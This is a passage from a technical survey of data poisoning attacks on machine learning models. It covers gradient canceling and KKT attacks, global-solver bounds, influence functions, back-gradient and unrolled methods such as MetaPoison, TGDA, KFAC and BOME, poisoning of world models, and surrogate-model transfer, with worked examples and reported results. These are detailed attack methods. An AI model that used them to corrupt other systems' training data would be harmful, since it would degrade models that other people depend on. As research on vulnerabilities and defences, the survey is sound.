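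An attacker who can place poison anywhere can also reach the target whenever the budget exceeds $\tau$, if fractional copies are allowed. The attacker can set the remaining components of the gradient as needed by moving a poison point at right angles to $w^*$, which changes its gradient without changing its margin. If the features must lie within a box, a budget of $\tau$ is still necessary but may not be sufficient.

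For least-squares regression, Lu and colleagues find no threshold, because the attacker can choose an arbitrarily large response and so cancel any gradient with even one point. A least-squares classifier with labels $\pm1$ does have a threshold, since a point's contribution $f^2-yf$ is never below $-\frac14$. In the example with target $-0.2$, the clean data and the penalty contribute $0.52$, so the threshold is again $0.52/0.25 = 2.08$.

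To see how $\tau$ relates to damage, consider $A$, the rate at which the clean loss rises when all the target's parameters are scaled up by the same factor. A model that is confidently wrong has a larger $A$ than one that makes the same predictions with little confidence. Suppose a logistic classifier has one parameter and no penalty, and all its clean examples lie at $1$ with label $+1$ or at $-1$ with label $-1$. Then every negative $w^*$ misclassifies all of them.

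| Target $w^*$ | Threshold, any features | Size of feature needed | Threshold, features from $-1$ to $1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $263\%$ | $1.28$ | $272\%$ |
| $-0.1$ | $19\%$ | $12.8$ | $111\%$ |
| $-0.01$ | $1.8\%$ | $128$ | $101\%$ |

If feature values are unbounded, the attacker can reverse the classifier with an arbitrarily small share of poison by aiming for tiny parameters and placing the poison very far from the clean data. When a box constraint keeps the poison within the range of the clean data, the attacker always needs more poison points than there are clean points. Here the box matters far more for limiting the damage than whether any one set of target parameters can be reached.

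The same two effects appear in the experiments. Lu and colleagues' Gradient Canceling attack generalizes the KKT attack to any differentiable loss. It starts from random training examples, keeps their labels, and adjusts their features by gradient descent. They took their target parameters from a method that overwrites a model's parameters without using any training data. On all ten MNIST digits, logistic regression has a clean accuracy of 92%, and the target parameters lower it by 71 percentage points. The table gives the drop in accuracy after retraining on the poisoned data.

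| Poison, as a share of the clean set | Gradient Canceling | With pixels clipped to the clean range | Gradient matching, an earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\%$ | $23$ | $11$ | $3$ |
| $10\%$ | $64$ | $27$ | $8$ |
| $100\%$ | $67$ | $29$ | $12$ |

Lu and colleagues put the threshold for this target at 115% of the clean set, using the formula for two classes, which they found more informative in practice. The version they prove for ten classes gives about 29%. A budget of 10% is below both thresholds, yet it does 90% of the damage that the target parameters would do. The threshold for reaching an exact set of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the budget an attacker needs for a given error rate. Clipping the pixels removes more than half of the attack's effect, so we can learn little from the unclipped results about attacks on images, where a pixel can't be brighter than white.

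### Searching for the best attack

An attacker who wants the most damage can leave the target open and treat the parameters as further unknowns. For logistic regression, Costa and colleagues maximize the logistic loss on the clean training data over the poison features and the parameters together, with stationarity as a constraint. The features lie between 0 and 1 and the labels are prescribed. The constraint is the earlier condition for logistic regression, with $\alpha_i$ in place of $1-\sigma_i$:

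$$-\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i+\lambda w=0,\qquad\alpha_i=\frac1{1+e^{-\theta_i}},\qquad\theta_i=-y_iw^\top x_i,$$

where the sum includes the poison points.

The aim is to find an attack that is provably the best, using the global solver SCIP. A global solver divides the range of the unknowns into pieces. On each piece it solves an easier version of the problem, called a relaxation, whose optimum is at least as high as the true one. If this upper bound is below the loss of the best attack found so far, the solver discards the piece. Otherwise it divides the piece again. The search ends when the overall upper bound equals the best attack's loss. Until then, the difference between the two, as a percentage of the best attack's loss, is called the gap.

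The weaker the relaxation, the slower the search, and the constraint above relaxes badly. It contains a sigmoid for every training example, and for the poison points also products of unknowns. Costa and colleagues remove the sigmoids with convex conjugacy. Let $\varphi(\theta)=\log(1+e^\theta)$ be the logistic loss and $\varphi^*(\alpha)=\alpha\log\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$ its convex conjugate. For every $\theta$ and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

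$$\varphi(\theta)+\varphi^*(\alpha)-\alpha\theta\ge0,$$

with equality only if $\alpha$ is the sigmoid of $\theta$. So let the solver choose the $\alpha_i$ freely and require the sum of these expressions over all examples to be at most zero. None of them can be negative, so all of them must be zero, and every $\alpha_i$ has its correct value.

This requirement still contains the products $\alpha_i\theta_i$. But multiplying the stationarity condition by $w$ gives $\sum_i\alpha_i\theta_i=-\lambda\|w\|^2$, so it becomes

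$$\sum_i\big[\varphi(\theta_i)+\varphi^*(\alpha_i)\big]+\lambda\|w\|^2\le0 .$$

The left side is convex, and this one inequality replaces all the sigmoid equations. In the one-parameter logistic example, the poison point $x_c=2$ gives $\hat w=0$ and $\alpha_i=\frac12$ for all three training points, so the left side is zero. Setting all three weights to 0.4 would also satisfy the stationarity condition at $w=0$, but the left side would then be 0.06, which violates the inequality. The same substitution makes the attacker's objective concave, which is convenient for maximization.

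The poison features are still multiplied by their weights in the stationarity condition. Costa and colleagues introduce $h_k=\alpha_kx_k$ for each poison point $k$ and use it in place of $x_k$. Stationarity is then linear, and the box turns into $0\le h_{k,j}\le\alpha_k$ for each feature $j$. The only remaining non-convex constraint is the definition of the score,

$$\alpha_k\theta_k=-y_k\,w^\top h_k .$$

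It contains one product for each parameter and one more for $\alpha_k\theta_k$. On Spambase, with 58 parameters, there are about 4,000 products for 69 poison points and 16,000 for 276.

A solver relaxes a product $uv$ with McCormick's four linear inequalities, which depend on the ranges of $u$ and $v$. In the middle of the ranges, the relaxation can be wrong by up to a quarter of the product of their widths. The solver therefore needs finite ranges for all the unknowns, including the model's parameters, which ordinary training doesn't bound. Here the penalty provides a bound. Since the loss is convex and equals $\log2$ on each example when $w=0$, a model trained on $N$ examples satisfies $\lambda\|w\|^2\le N\log2$. Costa and colleagues sharpen this bound and derive ranges for the other unknowns from it.

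These ranges are still wide. On a set of breast cancer biopsies, the weight $\alpha_k$ can take almost any value from 0 to 1 and the range of $\theta_k$ has a width of 56.5, so the relaxation can misjudge a single product $\alpha_k\theta_k$ by up to 14. By comparison, the best attack found with a 5% budget gives a total clean loss of only 46.

### How good are the local attacks?

Costa and colleagues tested eight data sets with budgets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the clean training set. They alternated the labels of the poison points between the classes. They first looked for strong attacks with a local solver, using five random starts on each of five random splits of the data. Then they gave the global solver one split per data set and one hour per run. They ran both the direct formulation and the new one, each with two sets of ranges, for a total of 128 runs.

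The local attacks lowered the mean test accuracy by up to 0.29, on a data set of forged banknotes with a 20% budget. On Spambase, a 5% budget lowered it by 0.26, and larger budgets hardly added to the drop. On stock market data, accuracy fell by at most 0.012, but the clean classifier's accuracy was 0.51, so it had little room to fall. Finding all five local solutions took less than a second on average, except on Spambase. Costa and colleagues didn't compare the attacks with random poison points, so these figures don't separate the effect of the optimization from that of the wrong labels.

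None of the 128 runs proved that an attack was optimal. The gaps ranged from 4.2% to 78.3% for the new formulation and from 4.2% to 227% for the direct one. The table lists five of the data sets at a budget of 5%.

| Data set | Mean accuracy drop, local attack | Gap, direct | Gap, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | $0.014$ | $227\%$ | $62\%$ |
| Forensic glass | $0.015$ | $39\%$ | $9\%$ |
| Banknotes | $0.132$ | $43\%$ | $18\%$ |
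| Spambase | $0.260$ | $10\%$ | $6\%$ |
| Stock market | $0.012$ | $4.2\%$ | $4.2\%$ |

With the direct formulation, the solver never improved in an hour on an upper bound that Costa and colleagues calculate with a formula, so even the gaps for that formulation use the formula's value. The new formulation improved on this bound in all 32 combinations of data set and budget, though only slightly on the stock market data. But it didn't produce better attacks. It found no feasible attack in six of the 32 cases, or eight with the tighter ranges, while the direct formulation with the tighter ranges always found one.

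A gap can be large because the attack is weak or because the upper bound is loose. The experiments can't fully separate these causes, but they do limit how much a local attack can have missed. On Spambase with a 5% budget, no choice of features for the same labels can raise the clean loss more than 6% above the best attack found, up to the numerical accuracy of the bounds. On the biopsies, the best attack could be up to 62% better, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

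The problem seems to lie mostly in the bounds, because the different formulations often reached nearly the same best loss. On Spambase, the local solver's average loss was about 908 at the smallest budget and 998 at the largest, and an hour of global search on one of the splits reached 913 and 999. However, the searches could all have missed the same better attack.

The gaps also measure loss, so a 6% gap doesn't mean that the error rate is within 6% of the worst case. On Spambase, the loss rose by 10% between the smallest and the largest budget while the accuracy barely moved. In other cases, many examples could cross the decision boundary with only a small rise in loss.

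### Regression and categorical features

For ridge regression, the stationarity condition is a polynomial, so there are no sigmoids to remove. But the products are harder to handle, because a poison point's gradient is its prediction error times its features, and the error itself contains the features times the parameters. In the one-parameter example, this produces the term $wx_c^2$, a product of three unknown factors. According to Costa and colleagues, Şuvak and colleagues (2026) let the attacker choose numerical features to maximize the squared error on the clean training data, and did more damage than an earlier benchmark attack. They solved the combined problem only to local optimality.

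Many regression data sets also contain categories, such as the neighbourhood of a house. The usual encoding has one 0–1 feature per category, exactly one of which equals 1. Earlier attacks treated these features as continuous and rounded them at the end. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues treat them as integer variables, which makes the attacker's problem a mixed-integer one.

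McCormick's inequalities are exact at the ends of a variable's range, so they represent a product with a 0–1 variable exactly, provided the other factor is bounded. A product of one parameter and two categorical features therefore becomes linear. If one of the features is numerical, a product of two variables remains, and if both are, the solver needs an extra variable to reduce the expression to products of two variables. The bounds on the parameters come from a sensitivity analysis of ridge regression, which bounds how far a given number of poison points can move the fitted model.

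For problems larger than toy examples, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use a heuristic that selects the categories and optimizes the numerical features through the KKT formulation. The heuristic produced a higher squared error than the earlier benchmark on both of their data sets, so optimizing the categories directly appears worthwhile even without a proof that the result is optimal.

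## Learners that are not convex

If a neural network's training objective is smooth, every minimum satisfies the stationarity condition $G(w,x_c)=0$. If the Hessian at a minimum is also invertible, the implicit function theorem applies there, and $-H^{-1}\,\partial G/\partial x_c$ is the exact derivative of that minimum with respect to the poison point. But the objective has many minima, and which one the victim reaches depends on the random initial parameters and the order of the training examples, which the formula does not account for.

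Suppose the learner has one parameter and the poison point only tilts the training objective by an amount $c$:

$$F(w)=\tfrac14w^4-\tfrac12w^2-cw .$$

For small $c$, the loss has one minimum near $1$ and another near $-1$. Gradient descent from $w=0$ reaches the minimum near $1$ if $c$ is positive and the one near $-1$ if $c$ is negative, so changing $c$ from $0.01$ to $-0.01$ moves the trained parameter from $1.005$ to $-1.005$. The implicit derivative at the first minimum is $1/(3w^2-1)\approx\frac12$, which predicts a decrease of only $0.01$. This prediction is correct if the victim updates the old model, since training that continues from $1.005$ ends at $0.995$. If the victim retrains from scratch, the parameter decreases by $2.01$.

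Stopping early can also give the computed derivative the wrong sign. At $w=0.5$, on the way to the minimum near 1, the second derivative is $-0.25$, so the formula gives a derivative of $-4$, although the minimum moves right as $c$ grows. With many parameters, the Hessian at such a point can be indefinite, with both positive and negative eigenvalues.

Even at an exact minimum, the Hessian may be singular. Writing the parameter of the one-parameter least-squares classifier as a product, $w=u_1u_2$, turns the classifier into a two-layer network. With the poison point at $x_c=1$, the best product is 0.25, which $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(1,\,0.25)$ both give. The Hessian at these minima is $4gg^\top$ with $g=(u_2,u_1)$, so it has no inverse. This does not hurt the attack in this case, because all the minima make the same predictions. The system $Hv=\nabla_wL$ has infinitely many solutions, and each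 gives the correct gradient, 0.28125.

### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where they estimate how a fitted model changes when one observation gets more weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples. If the learner minimizes the average loss and the example $(x,y)$ receives a small extra weight $\epsilon$, then

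$$\frac{d\hat w}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla_w\ell(\hat w;x,y).$$

Moving an example is equivalent to removing weight $1/n$ at its old position and adding it at the new one. For a small move this gives the implicit gradient again, and Koh and Liang call their attack mathematically equivalent to the earlier ones on convex learners. For a larger move they subtract the two loss gradients directly, which also allows changes to words or labels, though they didn't test such attacks. The estimate is still linear in the weight, and it can be less accurate than the ordinary derivative. When the poison point in the least-squares example moves from 1 to 2, the trained parameter falls from 0.25 to 0. The ordinary derivative gives a predicted value of $-0.13$, and the difference of gradients gives $-0.19$.

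Koh and Liang add a damping term so that the system can be solved when the Hessian is singular or indefinite, and solve $(H+\rho I)v=\nabla_wL$. Damping also changes the resulting gradient. In the two-layer example, $\rho=0.01$ gives a gradient of 0.280, close to the correct value. With $\rho=1$ the gradient is 0.188 at the minimum $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and 0.228 at $(1,\,0.25)$, so it depends on which of two equivalent minima training found. In the tilted example, the derivative at the minimum near $w=0.5$ is about 0.5, but at $w=0.5$ itself a damping of 0.3 gives 20 and a damping of 1 gives 1.33.

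For large models they avoid storing the Hessian. One option is conjugate gradients. The other, which they found much faster, starts from $v_0=\nabla_wL$ and repeats

$$v_j=\nabla_wL+(I-H_j)\,v_{j-1},$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen example, scaled so that no eigenvalue exceeds 1. On average this adds up the terms of the Neumann series $H^{-1}=I+(I-H)+(I-H)^2+\dots$ In a direction with curvature 0.5, the partial sums 1, 1.5, 1.75 quickly approach the correct value of 2. With curvature 0.01 the correct value is 100, and 50 terms reach only 39. If the curvature is negative, the sum grows without limit.

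Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits. The network had not converged after 500,000 iterations, and they needed a damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. However, they measured the actual changes by removing an image and continuing to train from the existing parameters. That is the favourable case in the tilted example, and a poisoner often faces a victim who trains from scratch. The network was also tiny, so the result is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

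Koh and Liang's attack avoids these difficulties because its inner problem is convex. They took Inception v3, a large image classifier, froze everything except the top layer, and retrained that layer to distinguish dogs from fish. This is logistic regression on features that the frozen layers compute. The attacker differentiates through those layers to find how pixels affect the features, but needs the Hessian of only the top layer. Koh and Liang ran a separate attack for each test image. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 57% of 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

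The changes to the pixels were too small to see, but they moved the top-layer features about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class, which is a large change in the convex learner's inputs.

### Topic models and recommenders

Some non-convex learners still have stationarity conditions simple enough to differentiate. One is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, asked how little an attacker must change a collection of documents to make LDA produce topics of the attacker's choice. They posed this as a bilevel problem and differentiated the learner's KKT conditions.

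Variational inference, a common way of fitting LDA, ends at a solution of equations such as

$$\eta_{kv}=\beta+\sum_dm_{dv}\,\phi_{dvk}.$$

Here $m_{dv}$ counts how often word $v$ occurs in document $d$, $\phi_{dvk}$ is the estimated share of those occurrences that belongs to topic $k$, $\eta_{kv}$ measures the weight of word $v$ in topic $k$, and $\beta$ is a constant. Further equations determine the shares, so changing a count changes the topic both directly and through the shares, much as the poison point in an SVM acts through both its kernel values and the other points' weights. Renumbering the topics gives an equally good solution, and ten topics can be numbered in 3.6 million ways. This doesn't affect the derivative, because the renumbered solutions are separate from one another and the attacker only has to follow one of them.

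Recommenders that factorize a table of ratings are harder. They predict user $i$'s rating of item $j$ as the inner product $p_i^\top q_j$ of two short vectors, which satisfy

$$\lambda p_i=\sum_j(M_{ij}-p_i^\top q_j)\,q_j,\qquad \lambda q_j=\sum_i(M_{ij}-p_i^\top q_j)\,p_i,$$

where the sums run over the ratings $M_{ij}$ that exist. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every prediction and the penalty unchanged, so with two or more dimensions the minima form continuous families and the full Hessian is singular. But if the user vectors are fixed, each item vector solves a ridge regression, and the same holds the other way round. Alternating minimization trains the model by solving these regressions in turn.

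Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, let an attacker add fake users and choose their ratings. They differentiate one regression at a time. For a fake user $i$,

$$\frac{\partial q_j}{\partial M_{ij}}\approx\Big(\lambda I+\sum_ip_ip_i^\top\Big)^{-1}p_i,$$

and they set the derivatives of the honest users' vectors to zero. This avoids the singular system, but it ignores the way the two sets of vectors respond to each other. Suppose one honest and one fake user both rate a single item 1, the vectors are single numbers, and $\lambda=0.5$. If the fake user raises their rating to $r$, the prediction for the honest user becomes $1-0.5/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, whose derivative at $r=1$ is 0.18. The approximation gives 0.32. The sign is right, which is enough for a small ascent step with a single rating, but with many ratings the errors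 can also tilt the direction.

Li and colleagues also attack a convex alternative that penalizes the sum of the rating table's singular values (the nuclear norm). Like the LASSO penalty, the nuclear norm has kinks, which they handle with a subgradient and some extra regularization.

They tested the attacks on MovieLens, a collection of 20 million film ratings by 138,000 users. One goal was to disturb predictions generally, and the other was to raise the rating of a chosen film. Optimized ratings did better than random ones at both. For the first goal, they measured how far predictions moved from those of the unpoisoned model, not how much less accurate they became. A variant whose fake users resembled real ones was slightly less effective. For the nuclear norm, they used only 1,000 users and 1,700 films because each training run took more computation.

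### Differentiating a training run in reverse

For most networks there are no such shortcuts. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore drop the stationarity condition and differentiate the training procedure itself. Let the learner take $T$ steps of gradient descent, $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,G(w_t,x_c)$. Each step is a smooth function of the parameters and the poison point, so the chain rule applies to the whole sequence. Starting from $s_T=0$ and $z_T=\nabla_wL(w_T)$, compute for $t=T-1,\dots,0$

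$$s_t=s_{t+1}-\eta\Big(\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_c}(w_t)\Big)^{\!\top}z_{t+1},\qquad z_t=z_{t+1}-\eta\,H(w_t)\,z_{t+1}.$$

The vector $z_t$ measures how a change in the parameters at step $t$ would affect the final validation loss, and $s_t$ accumulates the poison point's influence over the steps. The final value, $s_0$, is the gradient of the attacker's objective. Neither equation contains an inverse, so this gradient can still be computed when the Hessian is singular or indefinite.

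An earlier section trained the least-squares classifier for three steps from $w=0$ with $\eta=0.1$ and $x_c=1$. The reverse pass for this run is:

| $t$ | $w_t$ | $\partial G/\partial x_c$ | $z_{t+1}$ | Added to $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.16$ | $1.32$ | $-0.804$ | $0.106$ |
| 1 | $0.10$ | $1.20$ | $-0.482$ | $0.058$ |
| 0 | $0$ | $1.00$ | $-0.289$ | $0.029$ |

The total is 0.193, the true gradient for a victim who stops after three steps, where the implicit gradient gave 0.280.

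The recursion uses every $w_t$, which means storing 90 million numbers for 450,000 parameters and 200 steps. Back-gradient optimization, which Muñoz-González and colleagues adapted from hyperparameter tuning, recomputes the parameters by running training backwards, so the attacker stores only a few vectors of length $d$. The running time still grows in proportion to $T$.

Their printed algorithm recovers $w_{t-1}$ by adding back the gradient at $w_t$, although the forward step used the gradient at $w_{t-1}$. It also evaluates the second derivatives one step late. On the three-step run, the algorithm gives 0.214 instead of 0.193. The discrepancy vanishes as the step size shrinks. With momentum, the reversal can be exact, because the learner's current velocity determines the last step. But each backward step divides the velocity by the momentum factor, which magnifies rounding errors. With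 a factor of 0.9, they grow about a billion times over 200 steps unless the attacker stores some extra digits.

Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked small classifiers of spam and ransomware, each trained on 100 clean examples. On the spam data, when poison made up 15% of the combined training set, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a network with one hidden layer of ten units. On the ransomware data, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

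Another attack targeted ten-class logistic regression on digits. Poison making up less than 6% of the combined training set nearly doubled the error. When the attacker wanted 8s classified as 3s, less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

A convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters was much harder to poison. Adding ten poison points to 1,000 images of three digits, just under 1% of the combined set, produced no significant increase in error. Under the same conditions, the attack raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random label flips. Deep networks may be more resilient, as the researchers suggested, or the attack may have failed to find good poison points. A single test with ten poison points is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

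### Short runs on many networks

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, differentiate through only two training steps at a time. To see what this omits, start at a minimum and unroll $K$ steps. In a direction with curvature $h$, the result contains

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta h)^k=\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}$$

in place of $1/h$, so unrolling is a truncated Neumann series. With $\eta=0.1$, two steps capture 64% of the response where the curvature is 4, but only 0.2% where it is 0.01. The slow, cumulative effects of poison in flat directions are almost entirely missing.

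Huang and colleagues accept this error because they are more concerned about poison that fits one network too closely. The attacker doesn't know the victim's initial parameters, so such poison may have no effect on the victim's network. They therefore average the gradient over 24 networks at different stages of training and restart each network from new random parameters once it has trained long enough. The poison then has to move many different networks toward the attacker's goal at every stage of training.

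Their attacker wants one particular test image to receive a wrong label, and slightly alters existing training images while leaving their correct labels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded in 40–90% of cases when the attacker altered 1% of the training images and the victim trained from scratch. When the victim only fine-tuned a network that the attacker knew, altering about 25 images was enough for the attack to succeed every time.

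Their experiments support the emphasis on averaging. Poison made with a single network was ineffective, and success levelled off at about 24 networks. Restarting the networks raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. The number of unrolled steps mattered less. One was too few, but two to nine worked about equally well. The unrolled objective was a poor guide to success, since it levelled off after 25 attack steps while the effect on real victims kept growing for up to 200 steps.

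In one test, 300 networks were trained on the same 500 poison images, and about half of them misclassified the target image. An influence estimate computed at one trained network can't predict this split, even if it is accurate for that network. If the victim trains from a new random initialization, the attacker needs the average effect over many training runs.

The method was much less effective at raising the error across all images, adding only a few percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that an objective covering many images requires too much of the poison.

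### Total gradient descent ascent

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) aim to raise the overall error. In each round of their method, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), the attacker takes one ascent step along the implicit gradient, evaluated at the learner's current parameters, and the learner then takes 20 steps of ordinary gradient descent on the poisoned data. They use conjugate gradients to solve the linear system in the implicit gradient. They describe TGDA as unrolling with infinitely many steps, which is accurate at a minimum of the learner's loss if the step size is small enough for the Neumann series to converge.

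The attacker optimizes the parameters of a separate network instead of individual poison points. This network takes training images and their labels as input and outputs altered images. The number of unknowns therefore doesn't grow with the poisoning budget, whereas the back-gradient attack has to generate its points one by one.

The comparison below uses all of MNIST, with poison points equal to 3% of the clean training set. Each victim is trained from scratch on the poisoned data. Damage is the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points.

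| Victim | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | TGDA | Hours, back-gradient | Hours, TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | $92.35\%$ | $1.52$ | $2.53$ | $2.79$ | $27$ | $1.1$ |
| Three-layer network | $98.04\%$ | $0.05$ | $0.37$ | $1.50$ | $239$ | $15$ |
| Convolutional network | $99.13\%$ | $0.01$ | $0.09$ | $1.11$ | $2{,}153$ | $75$ |

On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network by 4.29 points and that of ResNet-18, a deeper network, by 5.54. MetaPoison's method lowered them by 1.13 and 2.05, though the accuracies printed for the first network imply a drop of 1.30, not 1.13. The method was designed for single targets, so lowering overall accuracy was not its best use.

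The attack more than doubles the number of errors made by the convolutional network on MNIST and by ResNet-18, even though these drops look small. When Lu and colleagues added as many label-flipped images as there were clean ones, the two MNIST networks lost at most 0.1 points. Heuristics that choose a target model by training on flipped labels therefore don't give an attacker a useful target here.

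Training set size explains part of the contrast with earlier results. Lu and colleagues repeated two older attacks on growing subsets of MNIST, always with 3% poison, and the damage shrank as the set grew. The same share of poison would therefore do less damage to a full data set than a successful attack on 100 or 1,000 images suggests.

Training the learner between attack steps was essential. If the attacker never retrained the model, the accuracy of the two digit classifiers fell by at most 0.05 points. Taking twenty attack steps for each learner step did slightly more damage than the default but took ten times as long. Restarting the learner from its clean parameters at every iteration reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop from 1.11 to 0.80 points.

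### Cheaper curvature and first-order methods

TGDA spends most of its time solving the linear system, and a few iterations of conjugate gradients may solve it inaccurately. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, replace the Hessian with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), a matrix that is easy to invert. They first drop the part of the Hessian that comes from the network's curvature and keep the part that comes from the loss, which has no negative eigenvalues. They then ignore interactions between layers. Finally, they approximate each layer's block by a Kronecker product $B\otimes A$, where $A$ is the average outer product of the layer's inputs with themselves and $B$ is the corresponding average for the gradients at its outputs.

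The inverse is then cheap. If $V$ is the layer's part of $\nabla_wL$, arranged as a matrix like the layer's weights, the solution is

$$B^{-1}VA^{-1}.$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has $10^{12}$ entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have two million. Both factors still need damping.

In the two-layer example at $(0.5,\,0.5)$, all four entries of the curvature matrix equal 1. KFAC leaves out the interaction between the layers, which turns this matrix into the identity and gives a gradient of 0.5625, twice the correct value. The gradient is also doubled at $(1,\,0.25)$. A constant factor only changes the step length, so KFAC does better here than heavy damping, which gave different answers at the two minima. In networks with nonlinear layers, the factor is not guaranteed to be constant.

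Liao and colleagues measured the error of several approximate inverses on linear regression with 500 parameters and 100 examples. Ten iterations of conjugate gradients had an error of 8%, 50 terms of the Neumann series had 14%, and replacing the Hessian with the identity had 49%. KFAC's error was below 1%, but KFAC is exact for this model apart from sampling noise. The experiment shows that short iterative solves can be inaccurate, but it doesn't test KFAC's accuracy on a deep network.

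First-order methods avoid second derivatives altogether. They replace the inner problem with the constraint that the learner's training objective must not exceed its minimum:

$$F(w;x_c)-\min_{w'}F(w';x_c)\le0 .$$

In a simple version, the attacker maximizes $L(w)$ minus $\mu$ times the left side. For large $\mu$, the best $w$ lies close to the trained parameters $\hat w$, displaced by about $H^{-1}\nabla_wL/\mu$. The gradient with respect to the poison point is then

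$$-\mu\,\big[\nabla_{x_c}F(w;x_c)-\nabla_{x_c}F(\hat w;x_c)\big],$$

which approaches the implicit gradient as $\mu$ grows. In the least-squares example with $x_c=1$ and $\mu=100$, the best $w$ is 0.2481 and the formula gives 0.2816, against the exact 0.28125. BOME, a method from 2022, uses the same constraint but adjusts its weight at every step, and it estimates the minimum with a few training steps.

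Liao and colleagues compared both approaches with TGDA, again with 3% poison. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with the hours of computation in brackets.

| Victim | Label flips | BOME | TGDA with Hessian | TGDA with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | $1.52$ | $2.22$ (0.4) | $2.78$ (0.7) | $5.40$ (0.4) |
| Multilayer network, MNIST | $0.05$ | $1.63$ (3.0) | $1.48$ (7.3) | $3.99$ (3.2) |
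| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | $0.17$ | $2.15$ (5.9) | $2.04$ (21.5) | $3.44$ (6.2) |

On the two networks, BOME did slightly more damage than TGDA with the Hessian and took less than half the time. Second derivatives apparently don't help an attacker much if the attacker can't solve the linear system well. KFAC did the most damage throughout.

The result for logistic regression is the most surprising, because its inner problem is convex and KFAC only approximates its Hessian. An attack with exact gradients should not do so much worse, so the standard TGDA attack probably solved the linear system poorly. Even the 5.40-point drop is far from the worst case. Gradient Canceling, which aims at a chosen target model, lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 11 points on the same digits, with the same budget and pixels kept within their normal range. The small drops for deep networks may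 therefore also be due more to weak attacks than to robust networks.

A better hypergradient also isn't always the best use of an attacker's time. Liao and colleagues also considered an attacker who perturbs the entire training set so that networks learn little from it. KFAC lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 42% in 3.8 hours, while conjugate gradients lowered it to 78% and BOME to 48%. A simpler method that doesn't solve the bilevel problem lowered it to 33% in under half an hour.

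First-order methods have also been applied to learners for which differentiating through training would take a great deal of computation. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attack world models, networks that predict what will happen next so that a robot or other agent can plan its actions. The attacker alters some of the recorded outcomes in the model's fine-tuning data. The first stage of the attack uses a method similar to BOME to search for a target world model that leads the agent to plan badly. The inner problem in this stage is the agent's choice of actions, and the training data is not yet involved.

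The second stage looks for data that produce the target model, as the KKT attack does for convex learners. Even if the target is a stationary point, a network's training may end at a different one, so Hu and colleagues choose the altered outcomes to make the training gradient at the network's starting parameters point toward the target. In simulated control tasks, altering a small fraction of the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the agents' performance. The main experiments assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture, its pretrained parameters and the loss used for fine-tuning.

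## Attacks without full knowledge, and cheaper attacks

Most of the attacks so far, like Hu and colleagues' attack on world models, assume that the attacker knows the victim's learner, and many assume that the attacker also knows the training data. Real attackers rarely know this much. Most of the attacks also retrain the model repeatedly, and a simpler method might do the same damage with far less computation.

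### Surrogate data and surrogate models

An attacker who lacks the victim's training data can use a surrogate data set. If the attacker also doesn't know the learner, they train a surrogate model of some plausible kind, compute poison points against it, and submit them to the victim. Xiao and colleagues found that surrogate data worked about as well as the real training set for poisoning PDF malware detectors, but their attacker knew the learner. Demontis and colleagues study an attacker who knows which features the victim uses but not its training data or type of classifier, and who can't query the trained model.

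They define the transfer of a poisoning attack as the validation loss of the victim's model after it trains on poison made for the surrogate. Let $L(x_c)$ be this loss and $L_s(x_c)$ the corresponding loss of the surrogate. The attacker can compute only the surrogate's gradient, and moves the poison point a distance $\epsilon$ along it. To first order, the victim's loss rises by

$$\Delta L\approx\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_s^\top\nabla L}{\|\nabla L_s\|}=\epsilon\,\underbrace{\|\nabla L\|}_{S}\;\underbrace{\cos\angle(\nabla L_s,\nabla L)}_{R}\ \le\ \epsilon\,\|\nabla L\| .$$

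The right-hand side is what an attacker with full knowledge would gain. The size of the victim's gradient, $S$, measures how sensitive the victim is to poisoning. The alignment of the two gradients, $R$, is the fraction of the possible gain that the surrogate attack achieves. If the victim's gradient is $(0.3,\,0.4)$ and the surrogate's is $(1,\,0)$, then $S=0.5$ and $R=0.6$, so a surrogate step of length 0.1 raises the victim's loss by 0.03, compared with 0.05 under full knowledge.

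A third quantity, $V$, is the variance of the surrogate's loss over different surrogate training sets:

$$V=\mathbb E\big[L_s^2\big]-\big(\mathbb E[L_s]\big)^2 .$$

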